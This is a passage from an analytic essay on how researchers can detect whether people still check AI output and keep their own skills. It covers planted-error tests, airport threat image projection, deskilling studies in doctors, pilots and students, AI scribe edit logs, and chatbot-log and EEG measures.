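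A study by Biro and colleagues (2025) is closer to everyday work with ambient AI. Primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained planted errors. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, yet the doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty ones unedited. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* adds that, on average, they missed the errors in about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Doctors must therefore have edited some drafts and left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of checking would overestimate how much its doctors check.

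Confidence doesn't prove that someone has checked, either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to find errors in the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

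Airports plant errors during real work. Guns and bombs are so rare in luggage that a screener could stop looking properly without anyone finding out. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the scan of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots the weapon, a message reveals that it was fake. The software also records each screener's catch rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners with a low rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

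Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught an average of 88% of the fake threats inserted into their X-ray images. They also asked 51 screeners there to rate 600 of these images. About 34% of the airport's images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was in a bag. Screeners can catch some of these fakes because they look fake, which wouldn't help them find a real gun.

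By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much easier the fakes are. The gap is still a good reason not to read 88% as the share of real weapons that screeners catch.

### The rare-target effect

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which changes how well people find them. In the *rare-target effect*, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

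*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other things, didn't reliably change. But their criterion for reporting a target became stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, so they were more inclined to decide that nothing was there. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.80 estimate.

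At the law firm, 10% of the summaries contained planted errors. If only 1% normally contain errors, the reviewer's usual catch rate is probably below 35%. For example, if her sensitivity stayed at 1.26 but her criterion became strict enough that she flagged 1% of correct summaries rather than 5%, she would catch only about 14% of errors.

Planted errors can also improve checking, but perhaps only for similar errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 25 of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, and telling students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the original 25. But when students looked for both T and O, and every planted letter was a T, they got no better at finding O. Likewise, planting wrong dates in contract summaries might teach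 a reviewer to check dates without helping her notice a missing clause.

The effect of feedback also depends on how common errors are. Caruso and colleagues found that the rare-target effect was larger when people learned after every search whether they were right. In the experiments where feedback helped people resist a chatbot, the chatbot was wrong at least half the time, so feedback gave people good reason to doubt it. If an AI is right 99% of the time, feedback will mostly confirm that there was no error to find, and may encourage people to stop looking.

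People may miss some errors because their minds wander. In a study of 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) linked missed rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). The study didn't involve AI, but mind wandering is a plausible cause of unnoticed offloading, since people don't usually decide to let their minds wander.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images had one, and combining several people's answers didn't reduce the misses. If three reviewers each miss 60% of errors independently, a majority vote will miss 65%. Acting whenever at least one reviewer flags an error would cut misses to 22% but produce more false alarms.

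### Planting errors in everyday work

People who know about a test tend to check more. Becker and colleagues cite research in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall. Even asking reviewers what share of errors they expect to catch gives them a hint of the test. Researchers could ask weeks earlier, among many other questions, or ask only half of the reviewers and compare the two groups' catch rates. An employer could instead tell everyone that the tests never stop, as airports do. The results would show how people check under permanent testing, so they would be useful only if the testing continued.

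Planted errors may also be easier to catch than an AI's own mistakes, which tend to fit the text around them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used mistakes that a model had made on questions where it had low confidence. People who saw its wrong answers adopted them more often than not, so people also miss errors that nobody planted. Researchers could make their tests more realistic by planting mistakes that the same AI made in the past. But somebody must already have found those mistakes, so the test would still leave out the ones that are hardest to find.

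In real work, a missed planted error can do harm. The reviewer who caught 14 of 40 planted errors let 26 through. A missed fake gun at an airport is harmless because it exists only on the screen, but a planted wrong dose could reach a patient. To prevent this, the software would have to hold back each test document and remove the error before anyone acted on it. A simulation avoids the danger, but doctors may be more or less careful when they know no patient is waiting.

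Waiting for an AI to make its own mistakes is safer than planting them, but it is slow. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted hospital notes that found six omissions and one invented detail. Five of the six doctors who reviewed the drafts removed the invented detail. The omissions were less clearly errors, because doctors writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time, so the 50 drafts provided only one clear test of checking. Better models will provide even fewer tests, since newer models already often answer all but the hardest of Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions correctly.

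Planting errors at a realistic rate has the same problem. At 1%, a researcher needs 4,000 documents to plant 40 errors, and someone who reviews 200 documents a month would take 20 months to finish them. Twenty reviewers could finish them in one month, which would give a useful average for the group. But each would see only two planted errors, far too few to show how much any one reviewer is checking.

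## What happens to judgment when the AI is taken away?

Planted errors show whether people check an AI's work while they have it. A withdrawal test takes the AI away and measures how well people do the work alone. In several experiments, people who had used AI did worse afterwards than people who hadn't. But few researchers asked participants how well they expected to do, so there is much more evidence of a loss than of people failing to notice it.

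### What a low score can mean

Suppose a trainee at an energy company spends three months handling customer complaints, each with an AI summary at the top. Her manager then turns the summaries off and asks her to judge 20 complaints from the original letters. She gets 11 right. We can't tell whether the summaries affected her judgment without knowing how well she judged complaints before she had them, and how trainees without summaries did over the same three months.

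If she also got 11 right at the start, while the other trainees went from 11 to 15, she has failed to learn. If she got 15 right at the start and the others stayed at 15, she has lost an ability, which is called deskilling. Or she may be as able as ever but unwilling to read long letters after three months of short summaries. In that case her score should recover within days, or as soon as someone pays her for right answers.

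Comparing people who used AI with people who didn't is only fair if the AI was assigned at random. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with optional AI, then without it again. Those who had requested help did worse in the final round than those who hadn't. The first round measured everyone's starting skill, but people who ask for help may also learn more slowly, which could explain the difference.

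### Ten minutes of AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In two of them, people worked through fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. In the other, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could get a solution by typing "answer?". After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. There was no penalty for skipping a problem or getting it wrong.

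| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: had AI / no AI | Skipped: had AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first fractions experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The rule excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened participants with a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap in solved problems fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

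Giving up explains at most about half of the gap. In the second experiment, people who had used AI skipped an extra 3% of problems but solved 6% fewer, so they also got more wrong. They may have been careless, or they may have lacked the practice of the people without AI, who had just done 11 problems themselves and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. The experiments don't show whether people tried less or had failed to learn. They are also poor evidence of lost ability, since people are unlikely to forget fractions in ten minutes and the researchers didn't test whether the effect lasted an hour.

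Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the AI.

| Use of AI | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so differences between them may explain why asking for answers seems harmful and asking for hints seems harmless. Neither group in the bottom two rows used AI, yet the people who ignored it scored 12 points higher than the people who never had it, probably because good solvers didn't need it. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less motivated from the start. All the groups did about equally well on the opening test, but three easy problems can't reveal small differences between people.

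*Designing Against Deskilling* offers better evidence, from an experiment with 704 people. Those who practised fractions alone later solved 65% of the test problems, and those who practised with an AI assistant solved 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants knew an unaided test was coming. The assistant gave only guidance unless users asked for the answer, which they did on 18% of problems.

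Some randomly chosen participants also got a short message after each problem about how much of the work they had handed to the AI. They asked it for fewer answers, and the messages raised their odds of solving a test problem by about half. This supports the idea that asking for answers does harm, although the messages may also have made people concentrate harder.

### Learning something new

Failure to learn is easiest to study in people who start with no knowledge of the subject. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

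Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing faults, a skill programmers need for checking AI-written code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

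Again, how people used the assistant seemed to matter. Twelve programmers relied on it to write or fix their code, and their three groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or stuck to conceptual questions, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach.

The AI group also rated their own learning lower, so they seem to have noticed some of the shortfall, though a rating on a seven-point scale can't show whether they noticed all of it. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the loss would be greater with autocomplete, because composing a question makes people think. If so, ambient AI would harm learning more than a chatbot does, but their experiment didn't test this.

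People in withdrawal tests may use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group did so, and about 25% still did in the next one despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruitment platform and watched screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI, and *Designing Against Deskilling* included an honesty check, but both are weaker safeguards than a recording.

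*Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes a larger study in high-school maths classes, in which Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 students unrestricted GPT-4 while they practised. Compared with students who never had the AI, those students did 48% better in practice and 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* adds that they didn't recognise the decline. This is some of the closest evidence of an unnoticed effect, but a failure to learn is especially hard to notice because the students hadn't necessarily got worse at anything. To see the harm, they would have had to know how much they would have learned without AI.

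Taking the AI away doesn't always reveal harm, because AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes studying a technical topic and writing an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate unaided test and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used it asked for explanations, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. The paper also cites a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, though not of junior ones.

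### Doctors who already had the skill

An established ability takes longer to lose than an afternoon's experiment lasts. The best-known evidence that AI can cause such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without it, and counted how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

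The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so other changes over those six months could have contributed. The review suggests seasonal variation, a different mix of patients and longer-term trends as possible factors. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The Hospitalist reports that the researchers were surprised to find a larger fall in centres with higher starting rates. Regression to the mean would produce that pattern, but it wouldn't normally produce a fall across all the centres.

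The Polish doctors also still had the software. Once it arrived, the centres chose at random which colonoscopies would use it, so a doctor could have it for one patient and not for the next. Some doctors may have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen. That lapse of attention might end soon after the software was removed.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

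| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. This is reassuring but not conclusive. The result for the experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. AI hadn't improved their detection rate, so they may have paid it little attention and had little to lose. The less experienced doctors did their final colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI also held up. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it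 "a reassuring signal".

A doctor would find this kind of decline hard to notice. A fall from 28% to 22% means finding adenomas in six fewer patients out of every hundred, and a doctor who misses a growth usually gets no immediate sign. Comparing the doctors' estimates of their unaided detection rates with their actual rates would show whether they had noticed, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study reports this comparison.

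### Steering and navigating

Some abilities survive long periods of automation better than others. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots could still steer without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to move the controls. They almost never strayed off course, though they made some speed and altitude errors. They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and six then failed to fly the published heading.

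The researchers also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter and disabled the usual warning. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred a decline from the pilots' training, which had covered both steering and beacon navigation thoroughly. Lack of practice alone can't explain the difference between the two skills, because none of the pilots still practised with beacons and only two ever practised steering with all the aids off. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same pattern in pilots who were trained to proficiency and then kept from flying for four months. Their physical skills held up, but their memory for procedures and their grasp of the situation got worse.

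Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The correlation could also mean that some pilots were distracted during the test. The questionnaire asked pilots how often they practised, but not how well they expected to do.

### "My intuition is rusting"

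*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 staff in a hospital system that had adopted AI to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster, and one administrator called the numbers "gold". But a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when a complex plan was wrong, and he said this now happened less often.

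Ehsan and colleagues call such changes *asymptomatic*, because they don't show up in measures of speed or quality. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans, said they had become slower at planning by hand. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI, and reported that it took them longer than it used to. This amounted to an informal withdrawal test with no comparison group.

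Interviews, like surveys, can find only decline that someone has noticed. A colleague who had declined as much as this doctor without realising it would say everything was fine. People who expect AI to weaken their skills may also believe they have declined when they haven't.

The researchers learned more when they compared what people said with what they did. One dosimetrist normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, but they watched her stop at one or two after seeing the AI's plan. When they asked her why, she said, "Maybe I'm skipping some of my usual tinkering." Her "maybe" suggests she hadn't fully noticed the change until someone asked, though this is a single remark.

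A few staff had found ways to test themselves. One made a plan each week without the AI. Another ran a weekly contest in which the team tried to predict the AI's output before running the AI, and whoever came closest won a coffee.

### Predict, then withdraw

To find out whether people notice a loss, researchers have to ask them to predict their unaided score before the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI help stops people from learning what they are capable of, but they didn't report asking participants how many of the last three problems they expected to solve.

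In *Designing Against Deskilling*, participants did predict, after practising, how many of the six test problems they would get right. Both groups underestimated their scores on average, by 0.93 problems among people who had practised alone and 0.53 among people who had practised with the AI. That difference of 0.4 is what we would expect if the AI users had failed to notice a small loss of skill. But the accuracy of the predictions didn't differ significantly between conditions, and there was hardly any loss to notice.

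Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI access had changed their scores, and the AI users' average guess was close to the real effect. So people can sometimes judge what AI has done to their learning, at least when it has helped.

A fuller test of ambient AI at work would go like this:

1. Recruit people who already do the job. Ask each of them how many of 20 cases they would get right without AI, then have them do the 20 cases.
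2. Randomly give half of them software with AI summaries and the other half the same software without summaries.
3. After three months, turn the summaries off. Ask everyone for a new prediction, then give them 20 new cases of equal difficulty.
4. Test everyone again after a few weeks without AI, and pay for right answers.

Suppose 200 complaint handlers take part, 100 in each group, with these average results:

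| | AI summaries | No summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score at the start | 15 | 15 |
| Actual score at the start | 14 | 14 |
| Predicted score after three months | 15 | 16 |
| Actual score after three months | 11 | 15 |

The effect of the summaries on actual scores is (11 − 14) − (15 − 14), or −4 points. Three of those points are a drop from the handlers' earlier score, and the other is an improvement they didn't make. The effect on predictions is (15 − 15) − (16 − 15), or −1 point. The handlers therefore failed to notice 3 of the 4 points. They seem to have realised that they hadn't improved, but not that they had got worse.

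Both groups were overconfident by one point at the start, so this cancels out when they are compared. If the change in each person's overconfidence had a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points either way. The final test would help explain the fall. If the AI group quickly returned to 14, they had probably lost effort or sharpness rather than the ability itself.

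As in the proposed GPS study, participants should not see their scores until the end. Making a prediction might also change how hard people try, since someone who predicts 15 may want to prove it right. The researchers could check for this by having a few randomly chosen people in each group skip the predictions.

Even this test would measure an unnoticed loss of ability, which isn't the same as unnoticed offloading. A handler may know that she relies on the summaries instead of judging the letters herself, and be wrong only about how much ability she has lost as a result. Before turning the summaries off, the researchers should also ask her how often she reads the original letters. To check her answer, they would need a record of which letters she opened.

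## Can logs, timing and brain recordings detect lost judgment?

A record of which letters the trainee opened is a *passive measure*, meaning that it is collected during ordinary work without asking anyone questions. Other passive measures include how long people take to accept an AI's output, what they change in it and where they look. These measures can sometimes rule out careful checking, but on their own they can't show that someone exercised judgment or believed they had.

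Passive measures suit ambient AI because they don't interrupt people, whereas asking for an opinion before showing a summary does. Logs can also cover the same people for months, long enough for a habit to form.

### What each signal leaves open

| Signal | What it records | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time before acceptance | Seconds between seeing the output and accepting it | Whether the person was thinking or answering the phone |
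| Edits | Words added, removed or replaced | Whether they checked the words they left alone |
| Opened sources | Clicks on links or original documents | Whether they read them, or already knew what was in them |
| Follow-up questions | Requests for reasons, evidence or changes | Whether they doubted the answer or just wanted more of it |
| Eye movements | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | Whether they weighed what they were looking at |
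| Brain activity | Electrical signals at the scalp | Which mental or physical activity produced the signals |

Suppose a doctor signs a 400-word AI-drafted note after eight seconds without changing anything. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading it would take 100 seconds, so she can't have read it all. But she was at the appointment, so she may have checked the drug dose and the treatment plan and recognised that both were right. A colleague who signs every note out of habit would leave the same record.

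Experience doesn't help tell the two explanations apart, because it makes both more likely. An experienced doctor recognises a correct plan faster, and has also had more time to get used to approving drafts.

Timing is more informative when researchers can compare it with a later result. Alam describes a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve, and they did persistently worse on later supervised test questions. If they had simply become quicker, their later results shouldn't have suffered. This is evidence that students lost practice, but not that they offloaded work without noticing.

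### Clicks below a search summary

Search summaries are probably the most familiar ambient AI. The best-known data on them come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app record the pages they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | With a summary | Without a summary |
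|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The two columns contain different kinds of search, so comparing them doesn't show that summaries halve the number of clicks. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. People may be less likely to click after a quick question even without a summary.

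Differences of this kind could produce the whole gap. Suppose people click on a result after 5% of quick questions and 20% of other searches, whether or not they see a summary. If quick questions made up 80% of the searches with summaries and a third of the searches without them, the click rates would be exactly 8% and 15%. These proportions are invented. Summaries probably do replace some clicks, but we can't work out how many from Pew's comparison. Google could measure this by hiding the summary from a random share of users.

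We can interpret the 1% figure without a comparison group. Whatever people were searching for, they hardly ever went directly from the summary to a source it cited. In nearly all cases, then, they didn't check the summary that way, though someone looking up a shop's closing time may reasonably not bother. The log also doesn't show whether people read the summary. Pew had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so a few people may have seen a different page in March.

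### What doctors change in AI-written notes

An *AI scribe* listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Because the software can save both the draft and the signed version, researchers can see every word that changed.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 doctors who tried a scribe for two months at the University of California, Davis. The scribe's vendor supplied data on edits, which give

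share of words changed = (words added, replaced or deleted) ÷ (words in the final note).

Across the 960 notes with this figure, the median was 9.0%, and doctors left 14.9% unedited. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found something missing from 18% and something invented in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts. If the notes with editing data were of similar quality, doctors edited at least 53% of them even though the drafts had no errors worth mentioning (68% minus the 14.9% left unedited).

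Those edits must have had some other purpose. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about why they change drafts. Seventeen mentioned correcting mistakes such as a misheard drug name, 25 mentioned billing, legal protection or matching the wording to the evidence, and 26 wanted the note to be shorter or more professional. The researchers had shown them examples of these kinds of edit, which may have raised all the counts.

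The content of a doctor's edits may therefore be a better guide than their size. Deleting three chatty sentences from a 400-word note might change 10% of it, while correcting a dose changes one word. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* looked at drafts from 200 appointments and found that most edits concerned clinical facts. Orders for tests and procedures made up the largest share, at 40.0%, and correcting an order shows that the doctor has at least read that line. Language style accounted for only 7.2%.

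Even edits to the content can be routine, though. According to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians' edits added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. The clinicians may have noticed overconfident claims. But one clinician in Guo and colleagues' study had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection, which can be done without reconsidering the diagnosis.

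In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) used logs to sort 207 clinicians by how much they changed the medical vocabulary in their AI drafts. They classed 175 as moderate editors and 28 as heavy editors. The other four made no measurable change to the vocabulary of any section. The researchers set the method to produce three groups, but the four clinicians with no measurable changes still merit a closer look. They may have stopped reading the drafts, read and agreed with every one, or corrected numbers, which this measure would miss.

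Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor the shares of unedited and heavily edited notes for signs that doctors are becoming less vigilant. This is cheap and seems worth doing, but if the unedited share rises from 15% to 40% after a software update, the hospital won't know whether its doctors have become less vigilant or the drafts have improved.

### The errors that get through

To find out, the hospital would have to measure the errors in the signed notes. Doctors' own reports may miss some of them. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, notes that independent evaluations have found more errors in speech-recognition software than its users perceive.

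Independent error counts also depend on what the checker accepts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and had AI models check the 565 resulting drafts. They found at least one error in 31.3% of the drafts. But when they gave one of the models a more lenient instruction, it accepted 79.0% of a sample of suspected errors instead of 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes they rechecked contained an error. An estimate of how many errors doctors miss would vary just as much.

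*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be the hardest errors to catch, because the doctor has to notice something that isn't there. Invented details can also get through. In the emergency department audit, the draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and the least experienced of the six doctors left them in.

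A computer can easily find some of the details that AI scribes invent, and searching for these is safer than planting errors. In Fox and colleagues' study, two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. A hospital could search its signed telephone notes for examinations and see which doctors had left them in. Someone would have to read the results, because some findings could be genuine, such as a temperature the patient took at home and reported.

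### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

Besides clicks and edits, chatbot logs sometimes contain users' outright statements that they are deferring. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It examined what it calls *disempowerment*, in which a person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit their own values.

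AI models did the sorting, so that nobody had to read private conversations:

1. A small model removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe.
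3. Where the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations. The model found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations and actions in 0.018%, but found no such signs for value judgments. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

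The researchers found that over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Small error rates can also distort estimates for rare categories. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05% for "severe".

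Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to an AI isn't disempowering in itself, any more than following a doctor's advice is. They also expect their figures for actual distortion to be too low, because people may act on bad guidance without realising it, or never return to the chat to say so. Searching chats for remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" finds only people who have noticed the problem, as interviews do.

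User ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average.

Most ambient AI produces no conversation to analyse. Someone who reads a search summary and closes the page, for example, leaves only a search term and a timestamp. This also limits CoTrace, which traces each decision in a chat to whoever introduced it.

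### Essay writers' brain activity

*Electroencephalography* (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while wearing the electrodes. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and a third used neither.

The researchers measured *connectivity*, or how closely the signals from different electrodes are related, and report that it was strongest in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, which only 18 people completed, former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in the alpha and beta frequency bands, which the researchers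 interpret as under-engagement.

The study became famous, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports scientists' warnings against reading too much into it. The most detailed criticism, *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), calculates that a study of this kind needs about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The study had only 54, though 95% is a stricter target than the usual 80%. The original paper also describes up to 1,000 statistical analyses without making clear how the researchers corrected for running so many.

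Some of the results don't fit the main finding. Stanković and colleagues counted significant connections in the beta band and found more engagement in people using ChatGPT than in people using no tool. Search engine users quoted their essays about as well as people who wrote unaided, which is some evidence against the idea that memory gets steadily worse as people hand over more work. The fourth session also reused earlier essay topics, and no group kept the same tool on a familiar topic, so nobody can separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of practice.

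A larger study would still have to establish what low connectivity means. Someone who writes an essay unaided has to remember facts, plan sentences and type them, while someone with ChatGPT may mostly read and paste. Their brain activity could differ because the ChatGPT user judged less, or because they typed and searched less. Stanković and colleagues add changes in attention, strategy and motivation as possible explanations.

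A simple control would be to have all participants read the same AI-written essay on a screen, half looking for weak arguments and half for spelling mistakes. If the two groups' EEG recordings differed, that would be some evidence that EEG can detect judgment.

The ChatGPT users rated their essays as less their own, which suggests they noticed that they had written less of them.

### Testing a signal against planted errors

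A passive signal is much more useful once researchers know how often it is wrong. Suppose a clinic suspects that doctors who sign notes quickly are missing errors. It plants a serious error in each of 200 draft notes, using software that removes the error before it can reach a patient's record. The clinic flags the doctor as rushing if the five ordinary notes they signed just before the planted one took them under 20 seconds each on average.

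The clinic shouldn't use the time spent on the planted note itself. A doctor who spots the error will stop to correct it, so that note will take longer and have more edits. The extra time and edits would then seem to predict who catches errors, even though they resulted from catching one.

| | Missed the error | Caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as rushing | 48 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 32 | 84 |

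The signal flagged 48 of the 80 misses, a hit rate of 60%, and 36 of the 120 catches, a false alarm rate of 30%. Doctors missed 57% of the errors in flagged cases (48 ÷ 84) and 28% in unflagged cases (32 ÷ 116). The signal is good enough to show the clinic which shifts are too busy, but not to accuse anyone, because in 36 of the 84 flagged cases the doctor was fast and still caught the error.

To look for unnoticed offloading, the clinic also has to ask the doctors whether they checked the notes. If the doctors say they properly checked 30 of the 48 notes that they rushed and where they missed the error, those 30 are the best candidates. In some of them, the doctor may really have checked and still missed the error.

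People can misjudge how AI affects them, as Wang and colleagues found when shoppers underestimated the influence of AI summaries. Tuning the signal to what doctors say about their own checking would be easier than planting errors, but the signal would then detect doctors who know they are skimming and misclassify those who skim without realising it as careful.

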